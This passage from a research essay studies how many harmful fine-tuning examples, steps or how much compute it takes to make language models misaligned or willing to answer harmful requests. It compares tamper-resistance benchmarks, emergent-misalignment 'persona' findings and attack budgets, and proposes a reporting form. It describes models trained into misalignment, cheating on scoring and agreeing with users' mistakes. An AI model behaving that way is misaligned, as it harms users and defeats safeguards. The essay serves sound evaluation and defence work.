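If a fall of 10 points counts as a flip, Qwen flips at 3,000 harmful examples with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it passes 10 points only at 5,940 examples, a dose not shown in the table. Both tests use the same weights, so the count nearly doubles because of a setting the customer can change after training. Very little reasoning is needed to hide the effect. In a separate test of the model trained on 4,500 harmful examples, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall from 21 points to 5. Reports that give a count for a reasoning model should therefore state the reasoning setting and preferably include a second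 count with reasoning off.

Kaplan also put 100 medical exchanges in the prompt, as if the model had already given those answers, instead of training on them. Even when all 100 were harmful, the model's score on the main test stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples. It gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it answered, but it ran out of tokens while still reasoning about another 46.

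Kaplan's results don't establish that harmful examples do far more damage in training than in a prompt. The prompt test used 100 examples, while fine-tuning used up to 6,000 and was never tried with only 100. The prompt test also ran only with reasoning on, which had almost completely hidden the effect of training on 4,500 harmful examples. A fair comparison would use the same 100 examples both ways, with reasoning off.

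### A brittle disposition or a second character

Suppose an evaluator finds that 50 examples of bad financial advice make a model broadly misaligned. The model's good behaviour may simply be brittle, so that a small push in almost any direction damages it. Or the model may already contain a second character, learned from all the villains and cynics in its training text, which the 50 examples switch on. Both explanations predict a low count. Both also allow the count to vary between seeds, since luck can affect when a brittle disposition breaks as well as when a second character takes over. They make different predictions about what the model is like afterwards:

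| Comparison | If the disposition is brittle | If training switches on a second character |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped models from different seeds | Misbehave in different ways | Misbehave in much the same way |
| Different learning rates or adapters | Change the kind of misbehaviour | Change how soon it appears |
| Different topics of bad advice | Damage different behaviours | Produce the same character |
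| Repeated answers to one question | Become less consistent | Stay consistent |
| Equally strong training on harmless data | Does much of the same damage | Does little damage |

Nadaf provides some of the strongest evidence for a second character. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same text twice, once with the speaker described beforehand as reckless and once as careful. The model's internal activations differed between the two readings in a similar pattern across four unrelated topics, so the model already had a general way to represent a reckless speaker. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while blocking this pattern. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero over three seeds, whereas blocking random directions of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

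This experiment covers one model. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning.

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes the name of the character it is playing. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini mentioned personas such as "AntiGPT" more often after rewards for incorrect advice than after rewards for correct advice. Recovery also seems to be general, which looks more like switching a character off than repairing separate kinds of damage. Askin and colleagues misaligned models with data from 12 combinations of topic and task, such as giving financial advice or summarising medical text. Training on good data from almost any of the 12 brought misalignment close to zero, even when the good and bad data came from different combinations.

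Other results are hard to explain with a single second character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never chose it, although they also gave many harmful answers. All six scored as more harmful when the researchers counted the worst of ten answers instead of a single answer, so none of them behaved badly all the time.

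In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found signs of a more general breakdown. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer each question in a morality questionnaire ten times. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. One measure of consistency between repeated answers fell by an average of 75% across four models.

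Fine-tuning on secure code did much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and lowered the consistency measure by 60%. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente think a model's character can become darker while its ability to play characters breaks down.

The brittle explanation also fits the effect of answer length in *An Emergent Mirage*, and the different patterns of misbehaviour that Domingues and colleagues found where the rates were identical. But they ran only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so their results can't show whether two runs of the same attack would produce the same character.

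The few repeated runs are no more decisive. Kaplan trained Qwen twice on the fully harmful data with different seeds. With reasoning turned on, its aligned answers fell by 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other. Both runs used 6,000 harmful examples, probably far more than the minimum. A second character would produce this kind of agreement, but a badly damaged model could also give the same score twice for other reasons. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar models, since internal readings of models trained with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full change.

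Evaluators therefore can't use existing data to tell the two explanations apart, mainly because nobody has compared many seeds near the smallest dataset that works. An evaluator could make this comparison by finding a dataset size at which about half the runs flip, training 20 models at that size with different seeds, and then repeating the process at a second learning rate. They would give each flipped model the full EMERGE test and ask it to describe itself, and would train matching models on harmless answers of the same length.

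If the flipped models all misbehaved in the same way and the harmless training had little effect, that would be good evidence for a second character. If behaviour varied far more between flipped models than between repeated tests of one model, the disposition would look brittle. A split between runs that flip and runs that don't wouldn't be enough on its own to show a second character, since a brittle disposition can also fail all at once.

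## Comparing budgets across models, sizes and evaluators

A flip count is more useful when an evaluator can compare it with another, perhaps for a larger model or from a different team. But two correct counts may measure different things. One team may count examples while the other counts steps, or both may count examples of very different lengths.

### Choosing a unit

The table lists seven possible units for an attack's size.

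| Unit | What can change without changing the number | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | Number of passes, length of the examples, learning rate | Someone who has little data, or whose uploads have to get past a filter |
| Examples seen | Length of the examples, batch size, learning rate | Few real attackers, but it allows conversion between the other units |
| Tokens | Model size, batch size, learning rate | A customer of a fine-tuning service that charges by the token |
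| Steps | Batch size, length of the examples, model size | An attacker in a defence paper with a step limit |
| Compute | Price of hardware, effort spent on collecting data | Someone with a few GPUs and a deadline |
| Money | Anything, if prices change | Someone with a fixed sum to spend |
| Loss reached | Every training setting | Nobody in particular, but it helps in comparing runs of one model on one dataset |

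The RepNoise and TAR papers both limited the attacker's steps, but real attackers are limited by GPU time rather than steps, and a step on 64 long texts can take a hundred times as long as a step on four short ones. Two of the attacks on TAR had the same number of steps and batch size, but the one that trained on the retain data used nearly three times as much compute as the one that trained on the forget data, probably because its texts were longer.

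Budgets in money are easy to understand, but they go out of date quickly and are often a poor guide to who could carry out an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) estimates that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Almost anyone could afford that. According to the paper, it is unclear whether attackers would have trouble getting the training data. If they would, it is better to measure budgets by the number of distinct examples, at least for topics where good examples are rare.

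### A worked conversion

The longest fine-tuning runs in *TamperBench* process 16,384 examples. Suppose that each example has 300 tokens and the model has 8 billion weights. A common rule for the compute is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model needs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, and the software needs about four more to calculate the gradients. The run processes 16,384 × 300 ≈ 4.9 million tokens, which takes

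6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the run in about 40 minutes, which would cost about $2 at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

Forty trials of this length would take 9.4 × 10¹⁸ operations and about 26 hours, and would cost about $79. The actual searches were probably cheaper, because Hossain and colleagues allowed six run lengths, which average 333 steps. If the search chose each length equally often, 40 trials would cost about as much as 13 of the longest runs. An attacker who copies a published recipe avoids the evaluator's search costs and pays for one run.

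The rule is approximate. LoRA avoids most of the gradient calculations for the original weights, which saves up to a third of the computation. Hossain and colleagues also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating part of the calculation and increases computation by at most about a third. The assumed length of the examples matters more, since examples of 600 tokens each would double every figure.

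### How published budgets compare

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether models resist attack better if they never learn dangerous material. They removed text on biology relevant to weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They report that the models resisted attempts to teach them this material, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens.

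To show how large this attack was, they listed the budgets of ten earlier papers that had used fine-tuning to bring out similar biological knowledge. The table below includes five of the ten, among them papers by Łucki and colleagues (2024) and Muhamed and colleagues (2025). The last column is batch size times steps.

| Attack | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples seen, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
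| Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

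The ranking of the attacks by size depends on the unit. By the listed figures, Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but processed about a twentieth as many examples. The *Deep Ignorance* attack is the largest by every measure in the table. It took 20 times as many steps as the table lists for Tamirisa and colleagues, but processed only 2.5 times as many examples and used 1.5 times as many distinct ones. The 500 steps listed for Tamirisa and colleagues match the revised TAR tests. Some of the original attacks ran for 5,000 steps, which would reduce the factor of 20 to 2.

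Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can easily undo leading methods for removing harmful knowledge within 16 steps. Even an attack that short can use many examples. At a batch size of 64, it would process 1,024, while the shortest runs in *TamperBench*, which also take 16 steps, process 256.

Even these conversions are uncertain, because O'Brien and colleagues recorded the highest value of each setting across a paper's experiments, so a row can combine settings that no single run used. For example, Qi and colleagues' most reliable attack on TAR used 6,046 distinct examples, not the 50,000 in the table. None of the figures is a flip count, because the table lists how long the runs were, and some continued well after the attack had succeeded.

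An evaluation can also train for many steps but try few settings. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and report a single learning rate of 0.00002 for all four runs. If the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, at least one of the two methods had a poor rate. Their plots show the average of the four runs, which would hide a single success. In a related experiment, they found that warm-up made training more stable and the attacks slightly more successful. The learning rate probably matters less over 10,000 steps than over 50, since even a low rate can change the weights a lot over a long run. Still, the result is better evidence that the models resist long training than that they resist a well-tuned attack.

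By the rule above, one run of this attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 50 times as many as the longest *TamperBench* run in the worked example, but only about 0.06% of the compute used to train the model on 550 billion tokens. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two GPUs but don't make clear whether this covers one run or all four, so a cost estimate based on that figure could be wrong by a factor of four.

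Budgets for removing a refusal do not belong in the same ranking as budgets for teaching missing knowledge, since a handful of examples can remove a refusal but can't teach the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found signs of this difference when they fine-tuned two small models from another team on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. One of the models had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text, but it was only slightly more resistant than the other. They suggest that filtering is effective against behaviour that needs precise knowledge, but not against behaviour that needs only a certain style of response.

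### Claims in examples and tests in steps

According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The first figure is in examples and the second is in steps, so the gap doesn't by itself show that developers exaggerate their defences' strength by a factor of ten or more. One pass through 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps at a batch size of 4, 625 at a batch size of 16, and 156 at a batch size of 64. A defence could therefore withstand 10,000 examples in its developers' test and fail after 300 steps in someone else's without the two results conflicting.

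This difference is easily lost in secondhand accounts. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier preprint of the same paper and give both figures in steps, which makes the gap between them look larger than the published wording supports.

The evidence for a gap is better where both tests used the same unit. TAR's original tests included attacks of 5,000 steps, and its developers reported that the safeguards mostly held. Qi and colleagues then restored most of the lost knowledge in 1,000 steps. Measuring how much developers overestimate their defences would require more pairs of tests like this one, with batch size and text length also matched.

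### TamperTest and its integral

A flip count records when a model crosses a threshold. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that covers the whole attack instead. They point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps resists better than one which fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their tamper resistance integral is

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

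where t is the training step and T is the length of the attack, here 500 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each step, so a model can't score well by being safe but useless early on and useful but unsafe later. The published scores run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must be averages over the attack. An integral over 500 steps would otherwise give much larger numbers.

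They tested 11 models every 100 steps during four attacks, which differed in their training data. All the attacks used full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8. These are some of the scores:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B with the defence LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.316 |
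| 6 | Llama 3 8B with the defence RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The score mixes a model's starting point with its resistance to attack. If safety times capability stays at 0.30 throughout an attack on one model and falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.10 on another, both models score 0.30, although the attack changed only the second. Most of the models in the test had no defence, so they had probably learned much of the biology already and the attack had little to restore. For these models, the score depends largely on how much biology they knew beforehand.

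TAR came last on the integral, but it could still have a high flip count if the count includes a utility limit. Its average safety was 0.917, which means that it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a readable answer. Its average capability was only 0.144. Dahlgren and Muhamed fairly conclude that TAR gets its safety by being less useful. But an attacker gains nothing from a model that can't answer questions, and under a utility limit that attack counts as a failure.

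Dahlgren and Muhamed also claim that the rankings are stable across attack configurations and reflect properties of the models. Their evidence is reasonable for the choice of data, since the leading models did well in all four attacks. For training settings, their only evidence is from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.314 at a batch size of 8 and 0.292 at a batch size of 4. They call this difference of 0.022 small compared with the full range of scores, but it is larger than seven of the ten gaps between models next to each other in the ranking. With a score of 0.292, Llama 3.1 8B would fall from fifth place to sixth.

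The comparison of defences is even closer. LAT leads the undefended model by 0.005, but LAT was applied to Llama 3 and the undefended model is Llama 3.1. Each accuracy also comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is up to 10 percentage points. Testing every model on the same questions makes the comparisons more precise than that, but probably not enough to separate 0.321 from 0.316.

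Both runs in the batch-size test had 500 steps, so the run with batches of 4 saw 2,000 examples and the other saw 4,000. The run with fewer examples did slightly more damage. That fits the distance heuristic, in which steps and learning rate matter more than the number of examples, but it could also be noise. The test didn't vary the learning rate, which usually matters most. A more convincing test of stability would attack all 11 models at three or four learning rates with several seeds and check whether the models' order changed.

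### Comparing models of different sizes

If two models flip after the same attack, the attack takes more compute on the larger one. The run of 4.9 million tokens in the worked example would take almost nine times as many operations on a model with 70 billion weights as on one with 8 billion. Larger models therefore look more resistant when budgets are measured in compute, even if they flip after the same number of examples or steps. The forum post separates the compute per step, which is fairly predictable, from the number of steps. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

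Researchers usually change the training settings along with the size, which makes existing results hard to use. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. To see how these methods affect bad behaviour, they first fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion weights to misbehave in four ways. This first stage closely resembles a fine-tuning attack, and its settings depended on size:

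| Behaviour | Learning rate, 7–20 billion weights | Epochs, 7–20 billion weights | Epochs, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on how a task is scored | 0.0001 | 5 | 10 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 0.0001 | 10 | 20 |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | 0.0001 | 5 | 5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.00001 | 2 | 7 |

The 70-billion-parameter models were trained with lower learning rates, between 0.000005 and 0.00005, to keep training stable. Five seeds were used for the smaller models but only one for the largest, because of the compute required.

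Those choices suited their purpose but would distort a comparison of flip counts. About 20 examples taught models of every size to agree with users' mistakes. An evaluator who counted distinct examples would report the same count for every size, while one who counted examples seen, including repeats, would get about 200 for the smaller models and 400 for the largest. Africa and Mani also left out any run in which the first stage failed to produce the bad behaviour, but those runs would be among the most important results in a test of resistance.

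Africa and Mani's later results also seemed to change with model size. Training for consistency usually reduced cheating in the smaller models but increased it in the largest. They call this finding exploratory, and because they used one seed and different settings, something other than size could explain it.

A single success on a large model proves that the attack can work, but after a single failure the attack could still succeed with as many as 95% of seeds. An evaluator who can do only a few runs on a large model can use smaller models from the same family to make a rough guess at the dataset size where the large model will flip, then use those runs to test sizes close to it.

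### TamperBench's larger models

Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary attacks on two larger models and concluded that they were about as easy to attack as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. With LoRA, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a jailbreak-tuning attack, the two Qwen models scored 0.88 and 0.89.

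The LoRA attacks on the larger models used 64 examples and 30 search trials, while those on the smaller models used 1,350 examples from a different dataset and 40 trials. Fewer examples and a shorter search should both make an attack weaker, yet the larger models scored higher. This seems to be good evidence that size gives little protection, though the difference in datasets leaves some doubt, because 64 well-chosen examples can be more effective than 1,350 weaker ones.

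Larger models may also score higher on StrongREJECT because they write better answers, even if they refuse just as often. The results support the claim that models with 32 and 70 billion parameters are easy to attack with 64 examples, but not that resistance falls as size grows or differs between sizes by any particular ratio.

### What developers and institutes do now

Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for testing fine-tuning attacks. Researchers measure the attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort. The technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't mention them at all, and the only exception Casper and colleagues knew of was gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

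A flip count measures the smallest attack that achieves a fixed outcome, whereas OpenAI's test gave the attacker a large budget and measured the outcome. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the results with other open and closed models. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. It could browse the web for biology, and it practised on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. Measuring what a large attack can achieve is more useful than a flip count for deciding whether a release could be dangerous.

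The test is less useful for comparing models because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, the paper does not give the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Without these figures, another developer could not repeat the test at the same strength. Counting distinct examples also works poorly for reinforcement learning, since the model may attempt one task hundreds of times and learn something different from each attempt. Evaluators would need to report the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the compute used.

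OpenAI got outside advice on its method from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed how OpenAI tested whether malicious fine-tuning could bring the larger gpt-oss model up to OpenAI's "High" risk thresholds for biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. It didn't assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Reviewing the method before release seems good practice for flip counts too, because a reviewer can object to a narrow search while there is still time to widen it.

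Government institutes have so far contributed mainly through research and software. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* and the paper by Casper and colleagues, and *TamperTest* runs on the institute's evaluation software, Inspect. None of this is a protocol specifying how many examples, trials and seeds an official test should use.

### A reporting form

Until a standard exists, a full report of each measurement would let other evaluators convert it into their own units. The form below has an invented entry for a model with 8 billion weights.

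| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, size, defences, reasoning setting | Model A, version 1.2, 8 billion weights, no defence, reasoning off |
| Behaviour | Test prompts, judge and its instructions, temperature | Share of 440 harmful requests answered, one fixed judge, temperature 0 |
| Flip rule | Threshold, required share of seeds, when to measure | Above 50% at the end of training, with 8 of 10 seeds |
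| Utility limit | Test, score before the attack, largest loss allowed | 45% on a general knowledge test, which must stay above 40.5% |
| Attacker | Access, permitted tools, permitted attempts | Has the weights, may use any form of fine-tuning, may retry |
| Data | Source, size of the collection, harmful share, average length | 20 examples from a collection of 500, all harmful, 300 tokens each |
| Training settings | Learning rate, schedule, warm-up, epochs, effective batch size, optimizer, template, adapter details | Full fine-tuning with AdamW at 0.00005, cosine decay, 5 warm-up steps, 5 epochs, batches of 4, the model's own template |
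| Size of one run | Steps, examples seen, tokens, operations | 25 steps, 100 examples, 30,000 tokens, 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations |
| Search | Ranges, method, trials, seeds per trial, discarded runs | 20 random configurations at each of four dataset sizes, one seed each, 11 runs outside the utility limit |
| Repeats | New seeds, and what each one changes | 10 per dataset size, changing the data order and the draw of examples |
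| Result | Successes at every size tested | 3, 9, 10 and 10 out of 10 with 10, 20, 40 and 60 examples |
| Flip count | Smallest size that worked, largest that failed | 20, with failure at 10 |

The adapter details are the rank, α, the formula for the multiplier and the layers. An evaluator can fill in most of the form from the training logs. The search field takes more discipline, because people tend to forget the trials they ran before settling on a plan. The form doesn't require the harmful examples. For dangerous topics, an evaluator could describe the data publicly and share the winning configuration only with the developer and other trusted testers.

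### An invented comparison

Suppose the evaluator now wants to know whether model B is more resistant than model A. In the first attempt, the evaluator uses one learning rate, 0.00005, and one seed at each dataset size. In the second, the evaluator tunes the attack separately for each model, then runs each model's best configuration with ten new seeds.

| Distinct examples | A, one rate and seed | B, one rate and seed | A, tuned | B, tuned |
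|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No flip | No flip | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 20 | Flip | No flip | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 40 | Flip | No flip | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 60 | Flip | Flip | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

After the first attempt, model B appeared three times as resistant as model A, with a count of 60 against 20. After tuning, both models had a count of 20, so the original difference came from the choice of learning rate. The search found that 0.00005 was already a good learning rate for model A, which lost too much general ability at higher rates. Model B tolerated four times that rate and flipped much sooner with it.

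The tuned result doesn't prove that the models are equally resistant, because eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%. If one more run on model B had failed at 20 examples, its budget would have risen to 40 examples, and it would have appeared twice as resistant. The evaluator should say that the test found no difference and report how many runs succeeded at each number of examples.

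The budget's unit still matters. If model B has 70 billion weights, flipping it with 20 examples takes almost nine times as much compute as flipping model A. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about two minutes instead of 14 seconds, which is still too short to stop an attacker.

An evaluator should claim a ratio such as "three times as resistant" only if both models were tested with the same flip rule, judge and data, the searches were equally thorough, and the counts are too far apart for a few unlucky runs to explain the gap. For example, if model A had flipped in all ten runs at 20 examples and model B in none of ten at 40, the evaluator could be confident that model B's count was above 40. Even then, the ratio would apply only to that data and range of settings.

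The evidence often supports only a ranking. If model A flips at 20 examples and model B hasn't flipped at 160 after a longer search, model B is more resistant to the attacks in that search, but the results don't show by how much. A ranking can also hold despite differences between evaluators if each of them tests both models and gets the same order.

Counts from separate teams are harder to compare. If one team tested only model A and another only model B, with different judges, data or searches, no comparison is justified. Both teams could partly correct for these differences by also attacking the same public model. A count of 60 suggests more resistance than the public model has if the same team's attack flips that model at 20, but a count of 50 suggests no extra resistance if the other team's attack also needs 50 for the public model. This correction works only if a team's choices shift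 every model's count by about the same factor. In the invented example, changing the learning rate cut model B's count to a third but didn't change model A's, so the teams would still need to tune the attack on every model, including the public one.
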